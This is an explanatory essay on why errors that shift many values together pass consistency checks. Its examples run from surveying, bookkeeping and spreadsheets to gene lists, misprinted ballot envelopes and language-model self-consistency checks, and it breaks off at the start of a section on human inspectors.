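# Self-consistent errors: why offsets, misalignments and frame shifts pass automated checks

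## What a consistency check compares

A consistency check compares the parts of an output with each other, or with other outputs from the same source, rather than with external facts. Accountants run one when they add up a column and compare the sum with the printed total. Programmers build them into databases, and AI researchers run them on language models' answers. A self-consistent error is a wrong output that passes every consistency check anyone runs on it. Such errors often come from a single mistake that shifts many parts together, as when every entry in a list moves down one row or a laboratory reads a gene from the wrong starting letter.

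Suppose, for example, that a shop keeps its customers' names in one column of a spreadsheet and their addresses in another. Someone pastes the address column one row too low, and the last address wraps round to the top.

| Row | Customer | Owes | Address in the file | Where the customer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adeyemi | £40 | 11 Church Hill, Lincoln LN1 | 4 Mill Lane, York YO1 |
| 2 | Brandt | £25 | 4 Mill Lane, York YO1 | 19 Harbour Road, Hull HU1 |
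| 3 | Costa | £60 | 19 Harbour Road, Hull HU1 | 7 Station Street, Leeds LS1 |
| 4 | Dhillon | £15 | 7 Station Street, Leeds LS1 | 52 Park Avenue, Derby DE1 |
| 5 | Eriksen | £110 | 52 Park Avenue, Derby DE1 | 11 Church Hill, Lincoln LN1 |

The shop's software has every column except the last. It counts five names and five addresses, so the row count passes. The debts add up to £250, which matches the ledger, and the total would be the same if the debt column had slipped too, because order doesn't affect a sum. Every address has a house number, a street, a town and the start of a postcode, so the formats are valid. No address appears twice. A stricter test compares the first characters of each postcode with the town. *Meet the data quality dimensions*, a UK government article of June 2021, gives this as an example of consistency. This test passes too, because YO1 moved down the column along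 with York, and all five bills go to the wrong house.

Five addresses can be matched to five names in 120 ways, and all 120 pass these tests, so the shop can't learn who lives where from a clean result.

Auditors use similar tests on real data. In *Data extraction quality*, a checklist for the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, Hackett advises them to compare record counts (150 suppliers in the client's system should mean 150 in the extract), then net totals, then absolute values. Hackett also warns of "data shifting", in which the extract is complete but its rows and columns are misaligned. Auditors can look for unexpected blanks and for text where there should be numbers. An empty cell in row 1 would have exposed the shop's slip if the last address had not wrapped round to fill it, but these signs don't help when every address cell contains an address.

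A verifier is any program, model or person that accepts or rejects an output. The shop's software is a verifier, and so is the postal worker who knows that no Brandt lives on Mill Lane. The postal worker can reject the file on sight because that knowledge came from outside the file.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) puts the idea in a general form. Write F(x) for the probability that a forecasting model gives in reply to question x. A check is then a pair of relations, R among the questions and S among the forecasts, with the rule:

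if R(x₁, …, xₙ) holds, then S(F(x₁), …, F(xₙ)) must hold.

For example, "Will it rain tomorrow?" is the negation of "Will it stay dry tomorrow?" (this relation is R), so the two probabilities must sum to 1 (this condition is S). A model that answers 70% and 50% fails the check. A model that answers 70% and 30% passes, and so does one that answers 10% and 90% the day before heavy rain. The definition also requires any correct set of forecasts to satisfy the rule, so a failure proves that something is wrong, but forecasts that pass may still be wrong.

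### Errors that scatter and errors that shift

The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM, 2012), which maintains the international vocabulary of measurement science, defines an error as the measured value minus a reference value. It adds that the error is unknown without a known reference value. A consistency check has no reference value by design, so it cannot determine the error.

Random error, in JCGM's definition, is the part that varies unpredictably when someone repeats a measurement. Systematic error is the part that stays constant or varies in a predictable way. A hand that trembles while reading a ruler produces random error. A tape measure that has stretched by 1% produces systematic error, and the error grows with the length, but it does so predictably. With t for the true value, b for a constant systematic error and eᵢ for the random error of the i-th attempt, each reading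 is

xᵢ = t + b + eᵢ.

Averaging many readings shrinks the random part towards zero, provided the random errors are independent and centre on zero. It leaves b untouched.

Precision is how closely repeated readings agree with one another, and accuracy is how closely a reading agrees with the true value. The *Data Quality Good Practice Guide* (Gregório and Duncan, 2026), written for the UK's National Physical Laboratory, illustrates precision with ten weighings of a 100-gram reference weight whose standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 0.001 grams. If the balance read half a gram too high, the standard deviation would still be 0.001 grams, because adding the same amount to every reading does not change the differences between them. The average of the ten would have a random uncertainty of about 0.0003 grams but would be wrong by half a gram. To test accuracy, the guide compares a temperature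 sensor that reads 23.2 °C with a calibrated thermometer beside it that reads 23.0 °C, give or take 0.1 °C.

A consistency check doesn't need a second instrument. Suppose a chemist records the constituents of a sample as 45%, 30% and 25%, which sum to 100%. A record that sums to 110% must contain a mistake. But if the chemist swaps the 45% and the 30% between substances, the sum is still 100%.

Three kinds of shift recur in what follows:

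- An **offset** adds a constant amount to every value or position. A clock that runs five minutes fast gives the wrong time all day and the right length for every meeting.
- A **misalignment** pairs two lists wrongly although each list is correct on its own, as in the shop's file.
- A **frame shift** changes where the grouping of a sequence starts, so that every later group comes out wrong. The digits 1211201021 record the hours 12, 11, 20, 10 and 21. Lose the first digit and they become 21, 12, 01 and 02, with a 1 left over. Each of the four is a perfectly good hour of the day, and only the stray digit at the end gives the mistake away.

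### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Barolo (2026) explains in *From Tokens To Agents* that the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, then the program selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process on the longer text. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives an example with a three-word vocabulary, where the probabilities after "The dog chased" are 0.659 for "cat", 0.242 for "ball" and 0.099 for "car". The next word is drawn at random according to these probabilities, so about one run in three continues with a word other than "cat".

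A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens these odds. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "cat" rises to nearly 0.9, and at 2 it drops to about 0.5. The program can also choose the most likely token every time, which Barolo calls greedy decoding. The same input then always yields the same output.

Sampling several answers means asking one model the same question repeatedly, with random sampling switched on, and comparing the results. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) take 15 samples per wrong answer, at a temperature of 0.5, and compare them with the greedy answer. They treat two answers as the same when each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" would count as agreement. Agreement here measures how strongly the model's probabilities favour one answer. In the three-word example, five independent draws all produce "cat" about 12% of the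 time at the ordinary temperature of 1 and nearly half the time at 0.5, although lowering the temperature adds no information about the dog.

A reasoning chain, or chain of thought, is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) credits such chains with large gains in mathematics, coding and science, and compares two systems on a riddle. The riddle describes something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. The system that wrote a reasoning chain considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and correctly chose the coffee bean. The system without one answered "sugar cube" and then defended that answer line by line, arguing that a sugar cube is white but looks dark in coffee, sits on a high shelf until someone crushes it, and stays dry until it lands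 in the tea. All the clues passed because the same model wrote both the answer and the reasons it fitted.

Self-critique is a deliberate form of that line-by-line review, in which someone prompts a model to examine its own output and, usually, to revise it. *SAFE* (2026) cites earlier work in which this improved answers without extra training or a second model. It also notes that a model may fail to spot an invalid step it has produced. *LOCI* (2026), which covers models that handle both images and text, attributes such failures to biases shared by the critic and the author. Shared biases are to be expected when both are the same model.

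### Three questions

People often say that an output "checks out" without saying which of three questions they have answered.

Checking whether the parts of an output agree with each other requires only the output itself. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) includes this check in its instructions for a model that grades other models' responses. The grader must look for statements that contradict one another, or a conclusion that conflicts with its own premises or calculations. A factual error does not by itself count as an inconsistency, so a response that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome and concludes that visitors to the tower should fly to Italy would pass.

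A consistency check can compare outputs from repeated runs. A model might argue coherently for 1912 in one run and for 1915 in the next. Neither answer contradicts itself, but they cannot both be right. This comparison misses errors that are the same in every run. If a spreadsheet is misaligned, ten exports of it will match because they all contain the same misalignment.

Checking whether an output matches the world requires an outside reference, meaning a fact obtained independently of the system under test. *Meet the data quality dimensions* uses eye colour to distinguish this kind of accuracy from validity. "Pale" is an invalid entry, while "blue" is valid but false if the person's eyes are brown. Someone has to look at the person to find that error, because the database alone can't reveal it. Hackett describes an audit client with net spending of around £20 million a year whose ledger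 showed more than £16 billion in transactions that netted off against each other. Because these entries cancelled out, they didn't affect the net total. The auditor found the figure suspicious because they knew how big the client was.

If everything in an output is true, its parts cannot contradict one another, and true answers to the same question cannot conflict. But parts that agree with one another, or answers that match, may still be false.

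### Why people rely on consistency checks

The obvious reason to count rows rather than telephone customers is speed. Counting rows takes a fraction of a second, while telephoning five customers takes much of a morning. A shop with five million customers can't call them all, so it will count rows.

A consistency check can expose a mistake even when nobody knows the correct answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) considers systems that evaluate chess positions better than any human, and models that estimate the likelihood of future events. A correct answer exists in these cases, but no human knows it at the time. People can still verify that two inputs are related in a way that means their outputs should have a matching relation. The paper found models that broke such rules in every setting it tried, and each violation exposed a mistake.

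Consistency checks are also good at catching random slips, which are a large share of the errors in ordinary work. Suppose a clerk types Brandt's £25 as £52. The total comes out £27 too high, and the slip stays hidden only if another one takes off exactly £27, which rarely happens when slips are independent.

Likewise, when a language model gives a different wrong answer on each run, the disagreement is a warning. Tan and colleagues tested a detector that samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. They scored it by the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would score 0.5. Across four models and two sets of questions, it scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied from run to run, but only around 0.5 or lower on errors that every sample repeated.

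Self-critique has also worked fairly well. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) had models verify their own answers over several rounds of correction, and their verdicts were right 70–87% of the time. Corrections based on those verdicts fixed more answers than they broke. As the rounds went on, the models caught more of their wrong answers but also raised more false alarms, becoming worse at recognising the correct answers still in the loop.

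## Why some errors leave every internal relation intact

The shop's file passed because none of its tests depended on who lived where. The same reasoning applies to consistency checks in general, and it takes four steps:

1. A check is a set of relations that correct data always satisfy.
2. An error turns correct data into other data. If the new data still satisfy the relations, the check passes.
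3. An error that preserves each of several relations preserves all of them together. More relations of the same kind therefore add nothing, whether there are three of them or three thousand.
4. Only a relation that the error breaks can reveal it.

In symbols, let d stand for the data, S(d) for the statement that the data satisfy the check, and T for the error, which turns d into T(d). The error is certain to pass if

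whenever S(d) holds, S(T(d)) holds too.

This is the invariance condition, and an error that meets it passes whatever the numbers are. Errors can also pass by luck, as when two in one file happen to cancel, but that depends on the particular numbers.

The argument is hardly more than logic. The practical question is which relations a given error preserves. Land surveyors have worked this out in unusual detail because most of their measurements are differences between one place and another.

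### Three heights

To find how much higher one point is than another, a surveyor sets up a level (a telescope that points exactly horizontally), reads a graduated rod standing on each point, and subtracts. Suppose the results for three points, in metres, are B − A = 4.0, C − B = 3.0 and C − A = 7.0. Going from A to C by way of B should give the same climb as going directly, and it does, because 4.0 + 3.0 − 7.0 = 0. Surveyors say that the loop closes. Here is how the loop responds to four different errors:

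| What went wrong | B − A | C − B | C − A | Gap in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 0 |
| The height of A is 3 metres too high | 4.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 0 |
| The rod's markings are 1% too close together | 4.04 | 3.03 | 7.07 | 0 |
| The surveyor writes 3.5 for 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 7.0 | 0.5 |
| Every result is 0.1 too high | 4.1 | 3.1 | 7.1 | 0.1 |

Suppose a survey measures the height differences between points A, B and C. Heights of 100, 104 and 107 metres fit the measurements perfectly, and so do 103, 107 and 110, because adding 3 metres to every height leaves the differences unchanged. A faulty rod that stretches every measurement by 1% also goes unnoticed, because the direct route from A to C still agrees with the route through B. A single slip that affects only one route makes the two disagree by half a metre.

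The error in the last row is systematic, but the loop still exposes it, because the route through B picks up the extra 0.1 twice and the direct route only once. *Network Quality Control* (Teunissen, 2024), a textbook on survey networks, derives a test for this kind of error, a constant shift in every leg of a loop. The test statistic is the gap divided by its standard deviation. A constant added to every height would stay hidden, because it cancels when the surveyor subtracts one height from another.

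One known height determines the offset. If a reliable benchmark puts A at 100 metres, then 103, 107 and 110 are wrong. A second known height determines the scale. If C is at 107, the climb from A must be 7.00, and a measurement of 7.07 means the rod is 1% out. Teunissen relates two systems of heights by the equation h = λH + t, where t is the offset and λ the scale, and counts the remaining checks as the number of shared points minus two, so two shared points leave none. If somebody had recorded the benchmark at C as 107.07, the faulty rod would have seemed accurate, and it would take a third known height to expose the problem.

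Teunissen extends the idea from heights to maps. Depending on what surveyors measure, a flat map can be wrong as a whole in different ways without contradicting a single measurement:

| Measurements | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|
| Angles, or ratios of distances | Position, orientation and size |
| Bearings from north | Position and size |
| Distances | Position and orientation |
| Distances and bearings | Position |

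A surveyor cannot work out the size of a map from its angles, however many are measured, because enlarging the map leaves them all unchanged. Measuring one distance is enough to determine the size, but the result will be wrong if the tape has stretched. People who compare judges' scores only with one another face the same limit. Engineers can avoid it in some cases by designing codes in which a shift breaks a rule.

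### Why the residuals stay the same

Real measurements never fit together perfectly, so surveyors write

z = Hx + e,

where x is the list of unknown heights, z is the list of measurements, e contains the measurement errors, and H is a grid of numbers recording which heights each measurement compares. In the example, let x_B and x_C be the heights of B and C above A. The three measurements should then equal x_B, x_C − x_B and x_C.

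Least squares finds the heights x̂ that minimize the sum of the squared misfits. The remaining misfits, r = z − Hx̂, are called residuals, and Teunissen builds all the tests for bad measurements from them.

Now suppose that an error adds Hc to the measurements, where c is some list of changes to the heights. For any trial heights v,

(z + Hc) − H(v + c) = z − Hv.

This means that v + c fits the bad measurements exactly as well as v fits the good ones. The best fit therefore moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residuals are

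(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂ = r.

The residuals are unchanged, and the computed heights are wrong by c. The faulty rod caused an error of this form. Setting c to 0.04 for B and 0.07 for C makes Hc equal to 0.04, 0.03 and 0.07, the amounts that the rod added. The slip cannot be written this way because it changed only the second measurement. Leaving the first and third unchanged requires c to be zero for both B and C, which would leave the second unchanged too.

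Prószyński (2008), in *The vector space of imperceptible observation errors*, calls errors of the form Hc "imperceptible" and proves that they depend only on H, that is, on which points the surveyor connects. A more precise instrument makes e smaller but doesn't make Hc any easier to detect. Prószyński also argues that any other linear method of estimating the heights will be wrong by the same amount, and a numerical test of two methods designed to resist bad measurements confirmed this.

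These errors can be much larger than the residuals. *On the space of imperceptible observational errors in linear Gauss-Markov models* (Prószyński, 2000) gives an example in which nine measurements link eight points in two loops. One loop fails to close by 0.35 and the other by 0.27, and the largest residual is 0.085. Prószyński changes two of the measurements by 5 and two by 10, and every residual stays the same. In another version, seven of the nine measurements are zero, and the residuals are again identical. The residuals depend only on the gaps in the two loops, so errors that don't change those gaps have no effect on them.

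More measurements make a survey safer against errors that arise separately. In a larger network that Prószyński analyses, 19 lines join 11 points, and two of the lines meet at a point C. If one of their measurements is too high and the other too low by the same amount, C comes out at the wrong height but the residuals don't change. A further line from C to another point would expose the two errors, unless its measurement was also wrong by a matching amount. Each extra line makes such a coincidence less likely. But a surveyor who measures the extra line with the same faulty rod will get a matching error every time.

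Prószyński also proves that a single wrong measurement can't be imperceptible as long as the rest of the network provides some check on it. But that check may not show which measurement is wrong. When the surveyor writes 3.5 for 3.0, least squares puts B at 103.83 metres and C at 107.17, and each of the three measurements then differs from its fitted value by 0.17 metres. The surveyor knows that something is wrong but can't tell which measurement to repeat, and this is true of any single loop. *When to Trust the BIM* (2026), a paper about locating a device by matching laser scans to a digital model of a building, also treats detecting a fault and attributing it as separate problems with separate measures.

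### Books that balance

Bookkeepers encountered the same problem long before anyone wrote it as a matrix. In double-entry bookkeeping, they record each transaction twice, as a debit in one account and a credit of the same amount in another. They periodically draw up a trial balance, which lists the balance of every account and compares total debits with total credits. If the totals differ, the books contain a mistake.

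The debit and credit totals in a trial balance stay equal if an error changes both by the same amount or moves an amount between accounts on the same side. AQA's *Verification of accounting records*, part of a British exam board's syllabus, lists six classes of error that a trial balance does not reveal. Most of the examples below come from SATHEE's *Trial Balance and Rectification of Errors*, a chapter on an Indian study site.

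| Class of error | Example | Effect on the totals |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Nobody records a sale of ₹10,000 to Mohan | Both are ₹10,000 too low |
| Original entry | The sale goes into the books as ₹1,000 | Both are ₹9,000 too low |
| Commission | The bookkeeper charges the sale to Ram | None, because the debit is still a debit |
| Principle | The cost of extending a building goes under repairs | None, for the same reason, although profit is now too low |
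| Complete reversal | Mohan's account gets the credit and the sales account gets the debit | They still match, because the two entries are equal |
| Compensating | The purchases total is ₹10,000 too high and the sales returns total is ₹10,000 too low | One mistake cancels the other |

Compensating errors are the odd ones out, because they pass only by luck. If the second mistake had been ₹9,000, the totals would have disagreed. The others pass at any amount, so they meet the invariance condition. (Textbooks don't all use "commission" in the same way. SATHEE also applies the word to a payment of ₹25,000 that a bookkeeper posts to the supplier's account as ₹2,500, which throws the totals out by ₹22,500.)

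When the totals disagree, the size of the gap can help locate the mistake. SATHEE points out that a bookkeeper who copies ₹459 into one account as ₹954 leaves a gap of ₹495, and that swapping digits always produces a multiple of nine. Entering a ₹750 item on the wrong side leaves a gap of twice that amount, ₹1,500. But if someone swaps the digits when first recording the sale, both accounts receive ₹954 and the totals agree, so there is no gap to help locate the mistake.

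According to the teaching site AccountingCoach, modern accounting software makes it almost certain that debits will equal credits, so the trial balance matters less to bookkeepers than it used to. A balanced set of books is therefore also weaker evidence that the entries are correct, because the software prevents most of the mistakes a trial balance could reveal, but a clerk can still charge Mohan's sale to Ram's account.

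### Does the size of the error matter?

The best objection to the argument is that real systems check more than sums and loops. Surveying software can reject a height above every hill in the district, and an accountant will query a negative cash balance. An offset of 3 metres might pass where an offset of 3,000 metres would not. If so, detection depends on the size of the error, and a big enough error will always be caught.

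A range check can miss an offset that shifts every point equally, and the size of the offsets it misses can be calculated. Suppose the software accepts heights between 50 and 150 metres. Points at 100, 104 and 107 metres can all shift down by up to 50 metres, or up by up to 43, and still pass. In general, if the limits are L and U and the data span a range s, the offsets that pass cover a width of U − L − s. That width is 93 metres here, but it would be only 10 if the points spanned 90 metres instead of 7. Range limits are therefore most useful when the data nearly fill the permitted range. In this example, an offset of 3 metres is far too small for them to detect.

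The limits work only because somebody took the figures 50 and 150 from a map or from knowledge of the district, which makes them a weak kind of outside reference. Heights of 3,100 metres break the rule "between 50 and 150", as the fourth step requires, so the objection is an example of the argument.

Programmers often derive a check's limits from the data itself, for instance by flagging any value more than three standard deviations from the average. If every height is 3,000 metres too high, the average is too. The limits move with the error, and the same points pass as before. Comparisons with earlier records can fail in a similar way if those records contain the same error. SATHEE advises bookkeepers who are trying to find a mistake to compare this year's trial balance with last year's and check for large unexplained changes. That might expose a building extension booked as repairs if the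 repair bill has suddenly tripled, but not if the firm books its extensions as repairs every year.

The objection fails for misalignments. A check on what an address may contain gives the same result whether the shop's column slips by one row or a thousand. A plausibility test could catch the slip only by linking a particular customer to a particular place, as the postal worker did.

Size matters in a different way for errors that do break a relation, because small ones can hide among the random errors. Geodesists, who measure the shape and size of the Earth, have a standard measure for this called the minimal detectable bias. As *A half century of Baarda's concept of reliability* (2026) explains, Baarda derived it in 1968. It is the smallest error that a test will find, given the chosen rates of false alarms and missed detections. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and an 80% chance of detection,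 Teunissen's formula for a single bad measurement, when the random errors are independent, comes to

minimal detectable bias = σ √(17.075 / ρ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the measurement and ρ is the share of an error that shows up in that measurement's own residual. In the three-point loop ρ is one third, since a slip of 0.5 left a residual of 0.17. If σ is 1 centimetre, a slip has to reach about 7 centimetres before the test will find it four times out of five. The surveyor's half-metre slip is far above that.

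This threshold is proportional to σ, so a more precise instrument lowers it. Prószyński calls errors below the threshold "relatively undetectable", since a perfect instrument would reveal them all, and calls imperceptible errors "absolutely undetectable". If nothing else in the network checks a measurement, its ρ is zero and its minimal detectable bias is infinite, so even an error of a kilometre would not change the residuals.

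## Lists that slip by a row: spreadsheets, gene tables and mailings

The shop's addresses could slip because the file matched them to names only by position, as spreadsheets often do. A single missing or extra cell in either list matches every name below it with another row's address.

In a correct two-column list, row i pairs aᵢ with bᵢ. If someone deletes the entry bₖ and the cells below it move up, each row from k down pairs aᵢ with bᵢ₊₁, except the last, where the second cell is empty. This spoils n − k + 1 of the n records, or about half on average if the slip is equally likely to start at any row. A stray extra entry shifts the column down instead, and so does a program that reads the column heading as the first entry.

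Baggerly and Coombes (2009), in *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines*, describe such errors in biology. In one data set, someone had deleted a single cell from an Excel file and the rest of that column had moved up, which mixed up the annotation of roughly a third of the data. In another, three files had probably gone missing, and most of the sample names were off by three places. Baggerly and Coombes concluded that the most common errors in such analyses are simple.

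Slips like these meet the invariance condition for counts, totals and formats, so somebody has to notice them in another way.

### The Duke gene lists

In 2006 Potti, Nevins and colleagues at Duke University published a method for predicting which chemotherapy drugs would work on a patient's tumour. They used a standard panel of 60 cancer cell lines whose responses to each drug were already on record. For each drug they picked the most sensitive and the most resistant lines. They then used data from microarrays, chips that measure thousands of genes at once, to find the genes whose activity differed most between the two groups. A model built on those genes classified the patients' tumours. The researchers also published a list of the genes for each drug, identifying each gene by its probe set, the sensors on the chip that measure it.

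Coombes, Wang and Baggerly (2007), in *Microarrays*, a letter to the journal that had published the method, reported that the lists were off by one. Probe set 1881_at, for example, appeared in place of 1882_at. Lecture slides by Baggerly (2026), in *Rigor and Reproducibility*, set part of the published list for one drug beside the list that the critics computed themselves:

| Published | Recomputed |
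|---|---|
| 1881_at | 1882_g_at |
| 31321_at | 31322_at |
| 31725_s_at | 31726_at |
| 32307_r_at | 32308_r_at |

(The letters after the number are part of the probe set's name, and the 2007 letter shortens 1882_g_at to 1882_at.)

Every name in the left-hand column is a real probe set. Moving each entry by one row doesn't change the length of a list or create duplicates. The group's heatmaps, which are coloured grids of each gene's activity in each cell line, didn't reveal the shift either, because their patterns depend on the measurements, not the names.

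Coombes and colleagues found the offset by repeating the work from the public data. Using the Duke group's own software and lists of cell lines, they reproduced the published heatmaps for six of the seven drugs. After they corrected the offset, though, the gene lists matched exactly for only three of the seven. The other lists contained genes that the software did not select. For the drug docetaxel, it produced only 31 of the 50 published genes. An earlier paper by a different team had named 14 of the other 19 as useful for separating the same patients on whom the Duke group tested its predictions. A shift of one row can't explain the 19 genes, and Coombes and colleagues suspected that someone had included them by mistake.

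Potti and Nevins replied in the same issue. They accepted that the lists were off by one, blamed a software problem and said they had posted corrected lists. They also wrote that the errors "in no way influence the primary results of our study", arguing that the training data, not the gene lists, define the models. On other points, they said the critics had not followed their methods.

Their defence is sound as far as the offset goes, because the model makes the same prediction whichever name appears beside a row of measurements. But for the same reason, even perfect predictions of patients' responses could not have revealed the wrong names, and the names matter to anyone who wants to use the list.

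A second paper from the group, by Hsu and colleagues (2007), had the same offset in its list of 45 probe sets for the drug cisplatin. Baggerly and Coombes looked up those probe sets in the published measurements for 30 cell lines and found no visible difference between the sensitive and resistant lines. When they moved each entry to the next row of the table, replacing 200075_s_at with 200076_at, for example, a clear difference appeared. Once they worked out which cell lines the group had used, the software reproduced the published heatmap exactly, along with 41 of the 45 list entries.

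The Duke analyses also had faults unrelated to the offset. The four cisplatin entries that did not match were probe sets for the DNA-repair genes ERCC1, ERCC4 and FANCM. Hsu and colleagues had cited such genes as a biological reason to believe the result, yet two of the four probe sets were not on the chip that supplied the data. For another drug, pemetrexed, the group had swapped the labels "sensitive" and "resistant", an error that could lead to patients getting the wrong treatment. In the data for testing a third drug, only 84 of 122 samples were distinct. When Baggerly and Coombes repeated the procedure without these mistakes, its predictions were no better than chance, so correcting the offset would not have made the method work.

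According to Baggerly, 117 patients enrolled in clinical trials that used the predictions. Duke ended the trials in November 2010, and five years later the US Office of Research Integrity issued a finding of fraud. That finding should be kept separate from the offset, which Potti and Nevins had acknowledged as a software fault in 2007. Coombes and colleagues wrote that year that they did not believe any of the errors they had found were intentional.

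### TransAlta's bids

TransAlta, a Canadian power company, lost US$24 million in 2003 because of a misaligned spreadsheet. It was bidding for transmission congestion contracts, which hedge the cost of moving electricity across New York's grid. In a press release that June, TransAlta (2003) said that its spreadsheet "contained mismatched bids" and that it had bought more contracts than it intended, at higher prices. Petroleum News' *Oil Patch Insider* reported that rows of data were misaligned and that the company had bid for 15 times the transmission it needed.

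Suppose a company wants three contracts, and someone pastes the column of prices one row too high, so that the first price moves to the bottom.

| Contract | Megawatts | Intended bid per megawatt | Bid after the slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | $1 | $12 |
| B | 20 | $12 | $3 |
| C | 100 | $3 | $1 |
| Column total | 620 | $16 | $16 |

The column totals are the same before and after the shift, but the maximum cost of the bids (the sum of megawatts times price) rises from $1,040 to $6,160. If contract A is selling for $5, the intended bid of $1 would have failed, but the bid of $12 wins all 500 megawatts.

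A sum of products depends on which price goes with which quantity, so unlike the column totals, it can reveal a misalignment, but only if someone knows roughly what the sum should be. A spending limit of $1,500, agreed before anyone opened the spreadsheet, would have stopped these bids, but not a slip that lowered the total.

TransAlta did not describe the checks it had made before bidding. In a blog post on the case, *TransAlta Corporation*, Pryor (2003) suspected that the company had done no formal tests and no systematic review. The company noticed the mistake only when the grid operator told it that the bids had succeeded, too late to withdraw them. It spent May trying to limit the damage as the contracts' value changed from day to day.

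### Envelopes and letters

In the autumn of 2020, voters in Brooklyn found other people's names and addresses printed on the return envelopes in their absentee-ballot packages. New York City's Board of Elections said the fault could affect up to 99,477 voters, according to NY1, a local television channel. The board blamed its printing company, Phoenix Graphics, which agreed to send out new packages at its own expense.

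Phoenix had won the $4.6 million contract after promoting a system called Electrack. In a letter accepting the job, its chief executive wrote that the system included "all of the electronic/camera security checks" needed to get the correct ballot to every voter, the news site THE CITY reported. Phoenix did not answer the site's questions, so it is unclear what the cameras compared. A camera that checked only for a legible return envelope with a registered voter's name on it would have passed all of these packages. To find the fault, it would have had to compare that name with the one on the outside of the package.

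The board did not explain the cause. Rodneyse Bichotte, a state legislator from Brooklyn, told THE CITY she had heard that a number attached to the board's data was in the wrong format, which shifted all the information so that each voter's return envelope went to a neighbour. Her account fits what voters saw. In a list sorted by address, the next row usually belongs to someone down the street. Neighbours tend to share a postcode, so a postcode check would often pass too.

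The voters exposed the error through many emails and calls to the board and local newsrooms. Each voter could check the envelope against their own name, which they knew without relying on any file.

Patients have found similar mistakes in the same way. On 5 May 2014 a breast clinic in Indiana mailed about 63,325 letters, and ten days later it began taking calls from people who had received somebody else's. In its notice, reproduced in Dissent's *St. Vincent Breast Center sends 63,000 letters to wrong patients* (2014), the clinic blamed a clerical error without saying what kind. In 2019 a Michigan practice gave its mailing company a list of 3,164 patients in which a human error had matched patients with the wrong addresses. The company mailed 2,487 letters before the practice learned of the error, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Michigan hospital alerts 2,400 patients of human error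 data breach*.

The Indiana clinic also had trouble notifying the people affected. It tried several times to obtain their correct names and addresses but could not verify the ones it had, so it published a general notice instead of writing to them.

### Formulas that break the pattern

Software can find some spreadsheet errors without knowing any of the right answers. *ExceLint* (Barowy, Berger and Zorn, 2018) describes a program that relies on people's habit of filling a column or row with copies of one formula. A formula that differs slightly from its neighbours is probably a mistake.

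ExceLint first records where each formula's inputs lie relative to the formula. The formula =A1+B1 in cell C1 uses the cells two columns and one column to its left, which gives the offsets (−2, 0) and (−1, 0). The program adds these to get a "fingerprint", here (−3, 0). When the formula is copied down to C2, it becomes =A2+B2 and its fingerprint stays the same.

The program then divides the sheet into rectangles of cells with equal fingerprints and measures how fragmented the result is, using the normalized entropy

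η = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log n,

where pᵢ is the share of the cells in the i-th region and n is the number of cells. A single uniform region has an entropy of zero, and an odd formula in the middle of it raises the figure. ExceLint tries out changes that would bring a formula into line with an adjacent region and so reduce the entropy. It ranks small changes highest, especially those that would match a formula to a large region.

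Suppose columns B to E of a sheet list the hours that five people worked in weeks 1 to 4, and column F lists their totals. The correct formula in F2 is =SUM(B2:E2), which has a horizontal fingerprint of −4 − 3 − 2 − 1 = −10. Leaving out week 4 gives =SUM(B2:D2), which has a fingerprint of −9.

| Cell | All correct | One mistake | One correct cell left | Mistake in every row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
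| F2 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −9 |
| F3 | −10 | −10 | −9 | −9 |
| F4 | −10 | −9 | −9 | −9 |
| F5 | −10 | −10 | −9 | −9 |
| F6 | −10 | −10 | −9 | −9 |
| Cell that stands out | None | F4 | F2 | None |

A single wrong formula in a spreadsheet column stands out because it differs from its neighbors. If somebody types the wrong formula at the top and copies it down the column, the formulas are as consistent as correct ones would be, and the spreadsheet program has nothing to flag. If one correct formula remains, it looks like the odd one.

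This last situation occurs in a real timesheet that Barowy and colleagues examined, where one total covers all four weeks but the five totals below it omit the fourth. They call such a pair of conflicting groups a "bug dual" and count the smaller group as the error, though they note that the larger group is sometimes wrong. They argue that picking the wrong group does little harm, since anyone who looks into the conflict will find the problem either way.

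In 2010 the economists Reinhart and Rogoff published an influential analysis of government debt and growth, and some of the averages in their spreadsheet left out five countries. In a test on that spreadsheet, the spreadsheet checker ExceLint highlighted four correct formulas because they differed from the 16 incorrect ones beside them. If those four had contained the same mistake, there would have been no difference to detect.

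Barowy and colleagues also tested the program on 70 spreadsheets. Its precision, the share of flagged cells that were real errors, averaged 64.1% per spreadsheet, and its recall, the share of errors that it flagged, averaged 62.1%. Both medians were 100%. The average precision is somewhat inflated because the 33 spreadsheets in which the program flagged nothing counted as 100%, although 22 of them did have no formula errors. In total, the program raised 89 correct flags and 223 false ones, so about 29% of its flags were right. The rival program CUSTODES raised 52 correct flags and 1,816 false ones, so about 3% were right. Recall is probably overstated for both programs, as Barowy and colleagues acknowledge, because their own search for errors will have missed some.

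None of this would have helped TransAlta or Brooklyn voters if their data were plain numbers and text. ExceLint gives every cell without a formula an empty fingerprint, so a column of addresses has the same fingerprints in any order.

### People and language models as inspectors

A person who reads the heading "Total Hours" can see that a sum that omits week 4 is wrong, even if every row has the same formula. Researchers have tested how reliably people notice such mistakes by asking them to inspect spreadsheets with known errors.

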